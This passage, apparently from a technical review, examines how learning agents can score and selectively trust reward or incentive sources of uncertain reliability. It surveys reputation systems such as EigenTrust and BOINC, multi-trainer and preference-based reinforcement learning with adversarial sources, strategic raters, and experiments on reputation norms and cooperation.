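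Another option is to give bad conduct more weight than good conduct. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) describes two such policies from BOINC, a platform on which volunteers lend their computers to scientific projects. Under the older policy, a volunteer's computer gained a good reputation slowly and lost it quickly. The newer policy cuts a cheater's reputation to the minimum at once. Chelărescu's review mentions a method of detecting deception that relies on the most extreme assumption, that a cheater will always remain one.

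The recipient could count each broken promise three times in the trust formula. A giver in the 1.1 game would then need 39 kept promises after one breach, instead of 19. But the score would no longer estimate the probability of payment. A giver that keeps 90% of its promises would eventually score about 0.75, so the recipient would refuse its offers of 1.2, even though accepting them would gain it 0.08 on average. The extra weight makes sense if it deters givers from breaking promises, or if one breach is a sign that the giver has changed its policy and will break more.

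It is also harsh on givers that fail by accident. In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2007) propose a mechanism for online markets that lets a provider admit a failure and reimburse the client. The mechanism records the client's feedback only if the provider claims the service was good. A giver that missed a payment could similarly pay it later and keep a clean record.

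### Starting without a record

A recipient that refuses strangers never gathers the evidence it would need to accept them. This is the cold-start problem, and the 1.1 Escape Room is a severe case. A stranger has a score of one half and would have to offer 2 to be accepted, but it can offer at most 1.1. The recipient keeps refusing because the record stays empty, so both agents stay at the start and get 0.

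The original game has a milder version of the problem. The recipient accepts a stranger's offer of 2, but if the stranger breaks its first promise, its score drops to 1/3. The stranger would then have to offer 3, but offers are capped at 2, so the recipient never deals with it again. A giver that keeps 90% of its promises is worth an average of 0.8 per deal to the recipient. But about one in nine such givers will at some point have broken more promises than they have kept, and the recipient will refuse them from then on.

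The recipient can avoid this by accepting some offers that it expects to lose on, in order to learn which givers are reliable. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly it can identify a reliable giver and how long they will deal with each other. Suppose half of all strangers in the 1.1 game always pay 1.1 and the other half never pay. Accepting a stranger's first offer loses 0.45 on average, but reveals whether the stranger is reliable. The recipient loses 1 to each unreliable giver and gains 0.1 from each deal with a reliable one, so it breaks even if it can make ten deals with each reliable giver.

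The recipient loses more from exploration if givers can have any degree of reliability. Suppose every probability of payment is equally likely, as the default prior assumes, and the recipient tests each stranger until the stranger breaks a promise or has kept nine. The recipient loses about 0.71 per stranger on average, and only one stranger in ten passes. Even if the strangers who pass never break a promise afterwards, the recipient needs 71 further deals with each of them to recover its losses.

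Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, use a fixed rate of exploration in file-sharing networks, where users' computers, called peers, download files from one another and some peers send fakes. When several peers offer a file, the downloader usually picks one with a probability proportional to its trust score. But it has a 10% chance of picking a peer with a score of zero, so that newcomers can build a reputation.

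Kamvar and colleagues also simulated 20 honest peers that always downloaded from the most trusted source available. One peer, different in each run, supplied almost every file it could. When peers instead chose sources at random, weighted by trust, the same peer supplied only about 8% of downloads. An agent that always deals with its most trusted partner can therefore exclude others that are just as reliable.

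A fixed rate of 10% may suit file sharing better than the 1.1 Escape Room, because a peer that receives a fake file can delete it and try another source. In the Escape Room, a recipient that pulls the lever for nothing loses 1, ten times the most it could gain from a successful deal.

The giver could instead take the losses of the trial period itself. It could offer a cautious recipient 2 for the first deal, 1.5 for the second, 1.33 for the third, and so on, always just enough for the recipient to accept given the giver's current score. In the 1.1 game, the giver would lose about 1.9 in total over the first nine deals and would have an overall gain from the 44th. A giver trained like Yang and colleagues' agents probably wouldn't discover this strategy, since it considers only the recipient's next learning update. A giver that planned further ahead could also be generous early in order to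 exploit the recipient later.

### Reports from other recipients

Recipients can share the burden of exploration by pooling their records. Jøsang and Ismail add up the evidence from different sources. If nine recipients have each seen the giver keep one promise, together they have enough evidence to accept 1.1. The reports must be independent, though, so a recipient that hears about the same payment from two others should count it only once.

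A recipient can also give less weight to reports from sources it trusts less. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a report of one kept promise counts as only 0.625 if the reporter's own record consists of five good outcomes. Reaching the threshold for 1.1 would then take 15 such reports instead of nine. A report from a stranger counts for nothing, so reporters have a cold-start problem too. The method also assumes that agents that behave well in their own dealings report honestly on others.

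EigenTrust makes the same assumption, but uses everybody's reports to score everybody at once. The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Each peer *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from peer *j* from its satisfactory ones, which gives $s_{ij}$. It replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides each result by the total over all peers, so that its trust in others, $c_{ij}$, adds up to 1. This stops a peer from gaining influence by reporting enormous scores.
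3. It asks the peers it trusts about the peers they trust, and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it: $t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}c_{jk}$.
4. It repeats this with friends of friends, and so on, until the scores stop changing.

For example, suppose a peer puts 0.8 of its trust in Bob and 0.2 in Carol. Bob puts 0.5 of his trust in a source, and Carol puts 0.1 of hers in it. After the third step, the peer's trust in that source is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. After enough repetitions, every peer arrives at the same list of scores, no matter whom it asked first.

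The full algorithm also reserves a fixed share $a$ of everyone's trust for a few peers known to be reliable, such as the network's founders:

$$\mathbf{t}^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{\top}\mathbf{t}^{(k)} + a\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here **t** is the list of global scores, $C$ is the table of all the $c_{ij}$, and **p** divides the reserved trust among the chosen peers. A peer with no experience of its own relies entirely on those chosen peers. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

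Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust with 63 honest peers, three of them trusted in advance, and a varying number of malicious peers that always sent fakes. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fakes, even when 70% of the peers were malicious. Most of these came from honest peers, which sent a fake by mistake 5% of the time. Without EigenTrust, peers downloaded many more fakes from malicious peers. The simulation assumed that the peers calculated the global scores correctly.

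An EigenTrust score can't be compared with the acceptance threshold, because it isn't a probability. The scores of all peers add up to 1, so in a network of 100 peers the average is 0.01, however reliable the peers are. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only relative, and that a peer's own scores don't separate strangers from peers that have treated it badly. EigenTrust also subtracts bad outcomes from good ones, which favours busy peers. A peer with 1,000 good and 900 bad outcomes gets a higher score than one with 95 good and 5 bad, although the second is far more reliable. EigenTrust is therefore better suited to choosing among several givers than to deciding whether to accept a particular offer. A recipient could use it to weight each reporter's evidence, then combine the evidence with the beta formula.

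Other agents' reports are also less useful if a giver treats each recipient differently. Jurca and Faltings distinguish a web service, which runs the same program for every client, from a barber, who decides how much care to take with each one. One client's experience is good evidence of what another can expect from the web service, but may be poor evidence of what to expect from the barber. Yang and colleagues' givers are closer to the barber, since each giver's incentive function produces a separate reward for each recipient. Such a giver could reward most recipients reliably and still exploit one of them.

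Kamvar and colleagues suggest combining the global scores with a peer's own experience, so that the peer can avoid a source that has treated it badly but serves everyone else well. They leave the balance between the two adjustable. An incentive recipient could reasonably rely mostly on reports at first and shift towards its own record as that grows.

Even when reports predict poorly, sharing them can discourage bad conduct, because a giver that breaks a promise to one recipient risks losing deals with all of them. This only works if recipients report honestly, and they may have reasons not to. Jurca and Faltings show that honest reporting can be rational for clients that keep returning to the same provider. In their mechanism, a client pays a small fine when its complaint contradicts the provider. A client that keeps complaining about bad service despite the fines shows the provider that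 it will always report the truth, which eventually makes cheating that client unprofitable.

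## How well do agents learn when they score their reward sources?

Agents that score their reward sources can learn well from a mix of good and bad ones, as long as the reliable sources outnumber the hostile ones or the agent has another way to check them. The evidence comes from experiments in which several people or programs of unknown reliability teach an agent. These experiments test two parts of reputation-based refusal: a record for each source, and a separate weight for what each source sends. They don't test refusal of a reward, and the sources gain nothing from what the agent learns.

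### Combining several trainers' votes

Guo and colleagues built their 2022 system for tasks where the environment rarely gives rewards. After the agent acts, each trainer says whether the action was the best one available. The system combines these yes-or-no answers into a single positive or negative reward, and the agent learns only from that reward.

It combines the answers in two ways. One is Bayesian. Let $Y$ be the trainers who said yes, $N$ those who said no, and $\tau_x$ the trust score of trainer $x$, computed from the beta formula given earlier. If good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action was good is

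$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad A=\prod_{x\in Y}\tau_x\prod_{x\in N}(1-\tau_x), \qquad B=\prod_{x\in Y}(1-\tau_x)\prod_{x\in N}\tau_x$$

The system averages two estimates of the probability, one from a Bayesian formula and one from a weighted vote. The vote's estimate is the yes-voters' share of the total trust, and its weight in the average equals the trainers' average uncertainty. The vote therefore matters most at the start, and the Bayesian formula gains influence as evidence accumulates.

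Suppose one trainer has 17 units of good evidence and 1 of bad, which gives a score of 0.9, and two others have 11 good and 7 bad, which gives 0.6 each. The first trainer says an action is good and the other two say it is bad. The Bayesian formula gives a 0.8 probability that the action is good, while the weighted vote gives 0.43. Average uncertainty is 0.1, so the combined probability is 0.76, and the agent gets a positive reward even though two of the three trainers disapproved.

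The system needs the vote to get started. When every score is still one half, the Bayesian formula gives 50% whatever the trainers say. The vote follows the majority, so three yeses and two noes give 60%.

When the system updates the trainers' scores from its combined answer, the size of the update equals its confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities of "good" and "bad". In the example, the gap is 0.53, so the system adds 0.53 to the good evidence of the trainer who said yes and to the bad evidence of each of the two who said no. After a near tie, the gap is small and the scores hardly change.

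The system also uses its confidence to decide whether to ask a question again. It stores all the trainers' answers about each action in each situation. When the same case comes up, it recalculates the result with the current trust scores, then asks the trainers again with a probability of 1 minus its confidence, or 47% in the example. The system can therefore correct an early mistake once it has learned which trainers to trust.

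Guo and colleagues first tested the voting part alone, with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each trainer had a 10% chance of answering any question, so about five answered each one. The researchers varied the trainers' average reliability from 51% to 100%, as well as how much reliability differed between trainers, and ran every setting 100 times. The combined method was more accurate than simple majority voting, weighted voting or the Bayesian formula in almost all settings. Its advantage over voting grew as the differences in reliability increased. When all trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, voting did slightly better, because there were no differences to learn. Of the 900 statistical comparisons, 487 were significant.

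They then trained an agent to cross a grid of 100 squares, some of them deadly cliffs, with five trainers who always answered when asked. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, the agent scored about 90% on a measure of closeness to the best solution, while an agent with a single trainer scored about 70%.

Asking again about doubtful answers helped when average reliability was between 55% and 90%. When reliability was below 80%, an agent that never asked again needed almost twice as many training steps, since a wrong stored answer could trap it in a loop. An agent that asked after every action needed about ten times as many answers as the other two, but learned a worse policy than the one that asked again only about doubtful answers. The benefit of asking again is less certain than the benefit of having several trainers, because only 38 of 100 tests found a significant difference.

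Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. If most trainers were wrong in the same way, the system would adopt their answers with high confidence and raise their scores.

### Checking trainers against the environment

An agent doesn't need a reliable majority if the environment gives it enough reward to judge the trainers by. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate each trainer's consistency $C$, the probability that the trainer's verdict on an action is correct. Suppose a trainer has approved an action $h^+$ times and disapproved of it $h^-$ times. If $P_1$ is the agent's current probability that the action is the best one, the new estimate is

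$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1-P_1)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

With eight approvals, two disapprovals and a $P_1$ of 0.9, the estimate of $C$ is 0.74. If the agent's own experience suggests that the action is bad, so $P_1$ is 0.1, the same verdicts give an estimate of 0.26. The agent repeats the calculation because a new estimate of $C$ changes what the verdicts imply about the action. It then averages the estimates over the situations it meets.

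Yamagata and colleagues tested this in a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer responded to about a fifth of the agent's actions. The agent's estimates of the trainers' consistency converged to the true values, and it earned more reward than both an agent that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer and an agent that learned without trainers.

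In separate runs with a single trainer, a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one of 0.8, because an agent can reverse every verdict from a trainer who is wrong 80% of the time and be right 80% of the time. Only a trainer with a consistency near 0.5 provides no useful information. Agents that wrongly assumed a consistency of 0.8 did much worse.

The method works best when the environment's own rewards are frequent, which is also when the agent needs it least. If those rewards are too rare to show which actions are good, the agent can't use them to judge its trainers either. The method also gives each trainer one overall score, so it wouldn't detect that a usually reliable trainer is unreliable in certain situations.

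### One signed trust value per source

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL, a system that gives every source a trust value. The agent trusts a source if the value is positive, ignores it if the value is zero, and reverses its feedback if the value is negative.

It works with preference-based reinforcement learning, in which sources send no rewards directly. Each source sees two recorded stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher rewards to the preferred behaviour, and the agent then trains on those rewards. TriTrust assumes that source $k$ prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ with probability

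$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(i)-R(j)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $R$ is the total reward the model gives a behaviour and $\alpha_k$ is the trust in source $k$. (This α is unrelated to the count of good evidence in the beta formula.) If $R$ is 2 higher for behaviour $i$ than for $j$, a source prefers $i$ 88% of the time if its trust is 1, half the time if it is 0, and only 12% of the time if it is −1.

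The system learns $R$ and all the trust values together, by making the observed answers as probable as possible. Let $\Delta R$ be the reward gap $R(i)-R(j)$, and let $y$ be 1 if the source preferred $i$ and 0 if it preferred $j$. The gradient of the training loss with respect to trust is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R$$

Training moves trust in the opposite direction to this gradient. Suppose the model puts $i$ ahead by 2, and trust starts at zero:

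- A reliable source prefers $i$. The term is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so trust rises.
- An adversarial source prefers $j$. The term is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = +1, so trust falls below zero.
- A random source prefers each half the time. The terms average zero, so trust stays where it is. If chance had already raised it to 0.5, the average term would be about +0.46, which pulls trust back towards zero.

These directions are right only if the reward model already ranks the behaviours roughly correctly. TriTrust therefore starts with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in every source, so the first training step counts all sources equally. It also keeps trust between −1 and 1, and reduces the influence of sources whose trust is close to zero.

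### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust with three other methods on three simulated control tasks. PEBBLE treats all comparisons alike, RIME filters out comparisons that look wrong, and MCP augments the set of comparisons so that wrong ones do less harm. Another agent trained directly on the true reward. Each of the four simulated sources judged a separate set of behaviours, so the system couldn't take a majority vote on each comparison.

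With three reliable sources and one adversary, TriTrust outperformed the other methods on all three tasks. In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm must sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME reached roughly half that rate, PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero, and the agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. In Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust reached a return of about 800 and kept up with the true-reward agent from the middle of training. RIME, the next best method, reached at most 570. In Door-Open, TriTrust kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

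When the fourth source answered at random instead of adversarially, the other methods did much better and the gap narrowed. TriTrust still came closest to the true-reward agent in Sweep-Into and matched it in Cheetah-Run.

RIME and MCP screen for individual wrong comparisons without using the source's identity. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that these methods weren't designed for a consistently reversed source. Testing TriTrust against them therefore shows the value of tracking sources, but not that TriTrust does so better than other systems that track them.

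The fourth task, Walker-Walk, had five sources: two reliable, two random and one adversarial. TriTrust reached a return of about 950. A version that instead learned each source's probability of answering correctly levelled off at about 850, then fell to about 700 late in training. When TriTrust kept its limits on trust but did not reduce the influence of sources with trust near zero, it levelled off at about 550, because the two random sources kept disturbing the reward model.

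An adversarial source was also more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons, agents trained with two reliable, two random and one adversarial source reached a return of 533, compared with 263 when a third random source replaced the adversary. Three of the four such pairs of mixtures the researchers could compare showed the same pattern with few comparisons, and the gap closed by 3,000 comparisons. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each setting had only five runs.

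All these sources were simulated. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to answers from real people, but only to rank a fixed list of items, not to train an agent. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces looked older. Scoring the workers raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%, probably because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy questions, leaving few bad ones to find. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers and adversaries, up to 44.4% of all workers, methods that scored each worker's competence held up much better than those that didn't. Scoring each source therefore mainly protects against bad sources, and adds little when nearly all sources are decent.

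### Why reliable sources have to outnumber hostile ones

Without some outside truth, the data can't show whether the reward model is correct or exactly backwards. Suppose three sources compare behaviours A and B. Sources 1 and 2 prefer A, and source 3 prefers B. Two opposite explanations fit equally well:

| | Reward of A minus reward of B | Trust in sources 1 and 2 | Trust in source 3 | Probability of each answer |
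|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources 1 and 2 are reliable | +2 | +1 | −1 | 88% |
| Source 3 is reliable | −2 | −1 | +1 | 88% |

The formula depends only on trust multiplied by the reward gap, so reversing the sign of both leaves the result unchanged. More comparisons don't show which signs are correct, because each new answer is equally probable either way. But an agent trained on the reversed reward learns to do what the reliable sources consider worst.

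Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine everything that matters about the reward except this sign. The proof requires the sources' comparisons to overlap. In the control tasks they didn't overlap, and only the shared reward model connected the sources.

TriTrust settles the sign through its starting point. Since the first step counts all sources equally, the reward model moves towards whichever side is larger, and the trust values then reinforce that choice. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 200 runs per mixture, without training a policy. They compared the zero start with a large random one, and counted how often the learned reward pointed the right way:

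| Sources | Zero start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With three adversaries, the system failed every time. It trusted the adversaries and inverted the rewards from the one reliable source. The random start did better in this case only because it doesn't follow the majority.

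They also tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten sources. With the zero start, the system found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones, and in about half when the numbers were equal. Random sources had little effect, although many of them could make the result less clear when the numbers of reliable and adversarial sources were close. Reliable sources therefore don't need to be a majority of all sources. Three can be enough when the other seven are one adversary and six random sources.

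The problem is older than TriTrust and doesn't depend on its formula. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) shows how to rank sources by how often they agree. Suppose three sources answer yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, yes and no are equally often correct, and the sources are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An observer who knows only these three figures can narrow the accuracies to two possibilities, because sources that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree exactly as often. Parisi and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that most sources are better than random.

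Their calculation also requires the sources to make independent errors. If several sources coordinate, their agreement looks like accuracy. Parisi and colleagues found that their method withstands a small coordinated group, but a large one could cause it to treat the group's answers as the truth.

One trusted source can replace a majority vote. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can observe the same reward from several situations, at most $q$ of which give false readings. The agent can recover the true reward from one situation it knows to be safe, or from a majority vote among more than $2q$ situations, which means at least three if one reading may be false. In TriTrust, a few comparisons from someone known to be reliable should likewise be enough to determine the sign. Hosseini and colleagues mention such outside anchors as future work.

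### What carries over to self-interested givers

An agent that receives incentives often has its own evidence for judging the givers. It can score them on whether they keep their promises, even if most are dishonest. It also gets rewards from the environment, as Yamagata and colleagues' agent does. The sign problem returns if the agent treats incentives as advice about which actions are good, or relies on reports from others that it can't check.

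TriTrust's assumption that there is one correct reward carries over less well. Its reliable sources all try to describe the same reward, so persistent disagreement is evidence of error or hostility. But two givers can honestly want different things. If three givers reward a recipient for picking apples and one rewards it for cleaning the river, TriTrust's logic would reverse the fourth giver's incentives, even though that giver may reliably give generous rewards. Hosseini and colleagues warn that, with people, reversing a dissenting source could similarly override a legitimate minority view.

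Reversal also depends on the source being consistently wrong. Hosseini and colleagues tested an adversary that reversed only some of its answers, alongside three reliable sources. When it reversed half of them, the system's trust in it settled near zero. When it reversed a quarter, trust ended up slightly positive, so the adversary kept some influence. The system still learned the right reward in every run, but this adversary reversed answers with a fixed probability and didn't react to its score.

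A giver that does react could exploit reversal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the recipient's learning step is proportional to $w(\eta_C-\eta_D)-1$, where $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ are the incentives for cooperating and defecting and $w$ is the weight the recipient puts on them. If the recipient reverses the giver's incentives ($w=-1$), the giver can offer 1.5 for defecting and nothing for cooperating. The expression then equals +0.5, so the recipient learns to cooperate as fast as it would from an ordinary reward of 1.5 for cooperating. The giver also gives away less reward, because it gives only when the recipient defects, which rarely happens once the recipient has learned to cooperate. A LIO giver should find this strategy by itself, because it calculates how each incentive changes the recipient's policy. A recipient that faces self-interested givers should therefore ignore the bad ones and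 never reverse their incentives, since no incentive has any effect at a weight of zero.

Even sources that want only a high score may change their answers to get one, depending on how the agent calculates it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who predict whether an event will happen and care about the weight that an algorithm gives them. Suppose an expert thinks the probability is 0.49. If the algorithm cuts the expert's weight in proportion to the distance between the prediction and the outcome, the expert does best by reporting 0, whereas squaring the distance makes 0.49 the best report. When the algorithm's own performance is also measured by the plain distance and the experts are selfish, then under mild conditions no algorithm can be sure of matching the best expert's record in the long run, although some algorithms can if the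 experts are honest.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) applies the squared rule to people who rate a language model's answers. After each round, the system multiplies each rater's weight by 1 minus a small multiple of that rater's average squared error. Raters then maximise their expected weight by rating honestly, and the system's average disadvantage compared with the best rater shrinks towards zero. But the system has to find out afterwards which answer users preferred, so this method also needs an outside source of truth.

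Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give algorithms that keep experts honest and match the best expert in the long run, but they prove this only for experts who think one step ahead. For experts who plan further ahead, they give an algorithm that keeps the experts honest, but their evidence that its performance gap with the best expert shrinks comes only from experiments.

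All three studies assume that sources want influence for its own sake. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead assumes that raters care about what the trained system does, which is closer to the case of a giver that profits from the recipient's behaviour. Such a giver may accept a lower score if it gains more from a dishonest incentive than it loses from the lower score.

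## What does reputation do to cooperation among learning agents?

Reputation can sustain cooperation among learning agents, but agents often fail to learn to use it. In some games, an honest agent's concern for its own record leaves everyone worse off. In most of the experiments below, agents use reputation to decide whether to cooperate with a partner. None of the experiments lets an agent refuse a particular giver's incentives because of that giver's record, although one includes agents that ignore all reputation-based rewards.

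### Indirect reciprocity and social norms

Under direct reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it, while under indirect reciprocity it goes by how the partner has treated others. Indirect reciprocity can work even among agents that rarely meet twice, as long as each agent can find out how a new partner has behaved in the past.

A social norm is a rule that assigns reputations. In the simplest models, a reputation is either good or bad, and an agent's new reputation depends on whether it cooperated and on its partner's reputation. Image scoring considers only what the agent did, while stern judging also considers whom it did it to:

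| Agent's action | Partner's reputation | New reputation under image scoring | New reputation under stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperates | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Defects | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Defects | Bad | Bad | Good |

Neither norm has a separate rule for refusing a payment. Suppose a giver with a bad reputation offers to pay for pulling the lever in Escape Room, and the recipient refuses and stays where it is. If observers count this as defecting, the last row applies, so image scoring gives the recipient a bad reputation, while stern judging gives it a good one. Stern judging would give the recipient a bad reputation if it accepted the payment and pulled the lever.

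However, observers see only a recipient's actions. If it pulls the lever, they can't tell whether it accepted the offered reward or left it out of its learning.

An agent can lose more from a bad reputation than it gains by defecting. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 5, agents meet a new partner every round, and everyone else cooperates only with partners in good standing. An agent that defects once saves 1 point, but its next partner then defects against it, so it misses out on 5. It can restore its reputation by cooperating in that round. Stern judging lets an agent defect against a partner with a bad reputation without this loss, but image scoring doesn't, so under image scoring the agent does better by continuing to help partners that exploit others.

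Reputation supports cooperation only if the other agents pay attention to it. If they defect against everybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, so no agent gains by cooperating. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium even under a good norm that makes cooperation possible.

### Why learners ignored reputations

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), an early study, found that reinforcement learners often end up in the equilibrium where everyone defects. The study used ten Q-learners, simple agents that keep a table of estimates of the long-run return of each action in each situation. The agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode, for 10,000 episodes. A central observer assigned reputations by stern judging, so the agents had to learn only how to respond to them.

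The agents reached only about 40% cooperation when the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost. When the benefit was five times the cost, stern judging worked hardly better than a norm that gives everyone a bad reputation whatever they do. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful agents, predict 70–75% cooperation in that case.

Anastassacos and colleagues trace the failure to two coordination problems. Agents have to agree on what a reputation means, because the labels "good" and "bad" mean nothing at first. Under stern judging, a group can learn to cooperate with partners labelled "good" and shun those labelled "bad", but it can also learn the reverse. In the reverse case, agents are labelled "bad" for cooperating with "bad" partners, so everyone ends up "bad" and cooperates. Cooperation suffers when some agents follow one convention and the rest follow the other.

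Without a central observer, agents must also agree on how to assign reputations. They get no reward for judging others well, and benefit only if better judgements later lead others to cooperate with them. Early in training, agents' behaviour changes so quickly that it barely predicts how they will act later, and defecting looks like the better choice.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to add fixed agents that always cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. The other was "introspection", which mixes into each agent's reward the payoff it would get from playing against itself. A defector would get nothing from its own copy, while a cooperator would get the benefit minus the cost. These are the results when the benefit was five times the cost:

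| Remedy | Central observer uses stern judging | Agents assign reputations themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little cooperation | Agents defect |
| Fixed agents | Reliable cooperation once 20% of agents are fixed | 30% cooperation among learners with 50% fixed |
| Introspection | Up to 75% cooperation | More than with fixed agents, but no shared convention |
| Both | At least 90% cooperation with 5% fixed | 80% cooperation with 50% fixed |

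The remedies work well together because they address different problems. Introspection makes cooperating more attractive, but it doesn't help the agents settle on which label to cooperate with. The fixed agents help with that by consistently rewarding one label.

When the agents assigned reputations themselves with both remedies in place, they settled on image scoring about 75% of the time. A group that judged refusals the same way would give a recipient a bad reputation for turning away an exploitative giver. However, these agents could only refuse to cooperate, and nobody offered them incentives.

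### When agents don't know whether their interests align

Agents may also be unsure whether they are in a social dilemma. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents with small neural networks on a range of two-player games. Each player has four coins and keeps them or puts them into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor *f* and splits it equally.

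If *f* is below 1, contributing harms the pair. If it is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 2 each player does best by contributing. In the uncertain version, agents see *f* with random noise that has a standard deviation of 2, enough to make one kind of game look like another. Reputations follow stern judging, except that they don't change when *f* is below 1. The table gives the share of cooperative moves, averaged over 20 runs:

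| Factor *f* | *f* known | *f* uncertain | Uncertain, with reputation | Uncertain, with introspection | Uncertain, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Uncertainty greatly reduced cooperation in games where cooperating was useful, and reputation restored part of it. But reputation didn't make the agents much better at telling the games apart. When Orzan and colleagues made 90% of the population fixed agents that follow the norm, cooperation rose to 0.98 at *f* = 1.5, but it also reached 0.45 at *f* = 0.5, where cooperating wastes coins. The fixed agents saw the same noisy values and often mistook a game where cooperating is harmful for one where it is useful.

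In a version with simple Q-learners and no uncertainty, reputation alone was enough for cooperation at *f* = 1.5. This seems to contradict the 2021 result. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the smaller gap between the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Another likely cause is that each pair in their study played 200 rounds together. From the second round on, a partner's reputation mostly reflected how the partner had just treated that same agent, so the mechanism may have been closer to direct reciprocity.

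As in the 2021 study, agents could refuse to cooperate but had no incentives to refuse.

### Agents that learn to assign reputations

Agents can learn to assign useful reputations under Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), the method in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which neighbours' assessments affect an agent's reward. Each agent trains one network to choose its moves and another to assess its neighbours. An agent learns from

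$$r = \beta\, r^{\text{env}} + (1-\beta)\, P\, r^{\text{env}}$$

Here $r^{\text{env}}$ is the agent's reward from the game, $P$ is its reputation between 0 and 1, and β is the share of the reward that reputation can't affect. With β at 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from only 60% of what it earned. Its neighbours can therefore make a profitable defection much less attractive by lowering its reputation.

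The experiments placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours. Agents got 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In one prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 1.3 and a lone cooperator −0.3. LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time. Agents without reputations never cooperated, and neither did agents that could see reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them. In a milder dilemma, with rewards of 1.1 and −0.1, the agents that could only see reputations cooperated 95% of the time.

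LR2 is fragile when some agents don't take part. In a slightly harsher game than the first one, the researchers added agents that learned only from their environmental reward. Cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when these agents made up 10% of the population, and to zero when they made up 30%. This is the closest any experiment in this section comes to testing the refusal of incentives, because the added agents kept their neighbours' influence out of the reward they learned from. But they excluded every neighbour's influence, and most of their neighbours were using it to support cooperation. The result suggests that blanket refusal can harm cooperation, but doesn't show what would happen if agents refused only untrustworthy sources.

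The number of partners also matters. Cooperation fell to 1% when agents had eight neighbours instead of four. When agents met random partners, cooperation stayed near 99% with one or four opponents per round but dropped to zero with eight.

The researchers also compared LR2 with fixed norms. One was simple standing, which condemns only defection against a well-reputed partner, so an agent may either help or refuse a badly reputed one. The table shows how often agents cooperated as the lone defector's payoff increased:

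| Lone defector's payoff | LR2 | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

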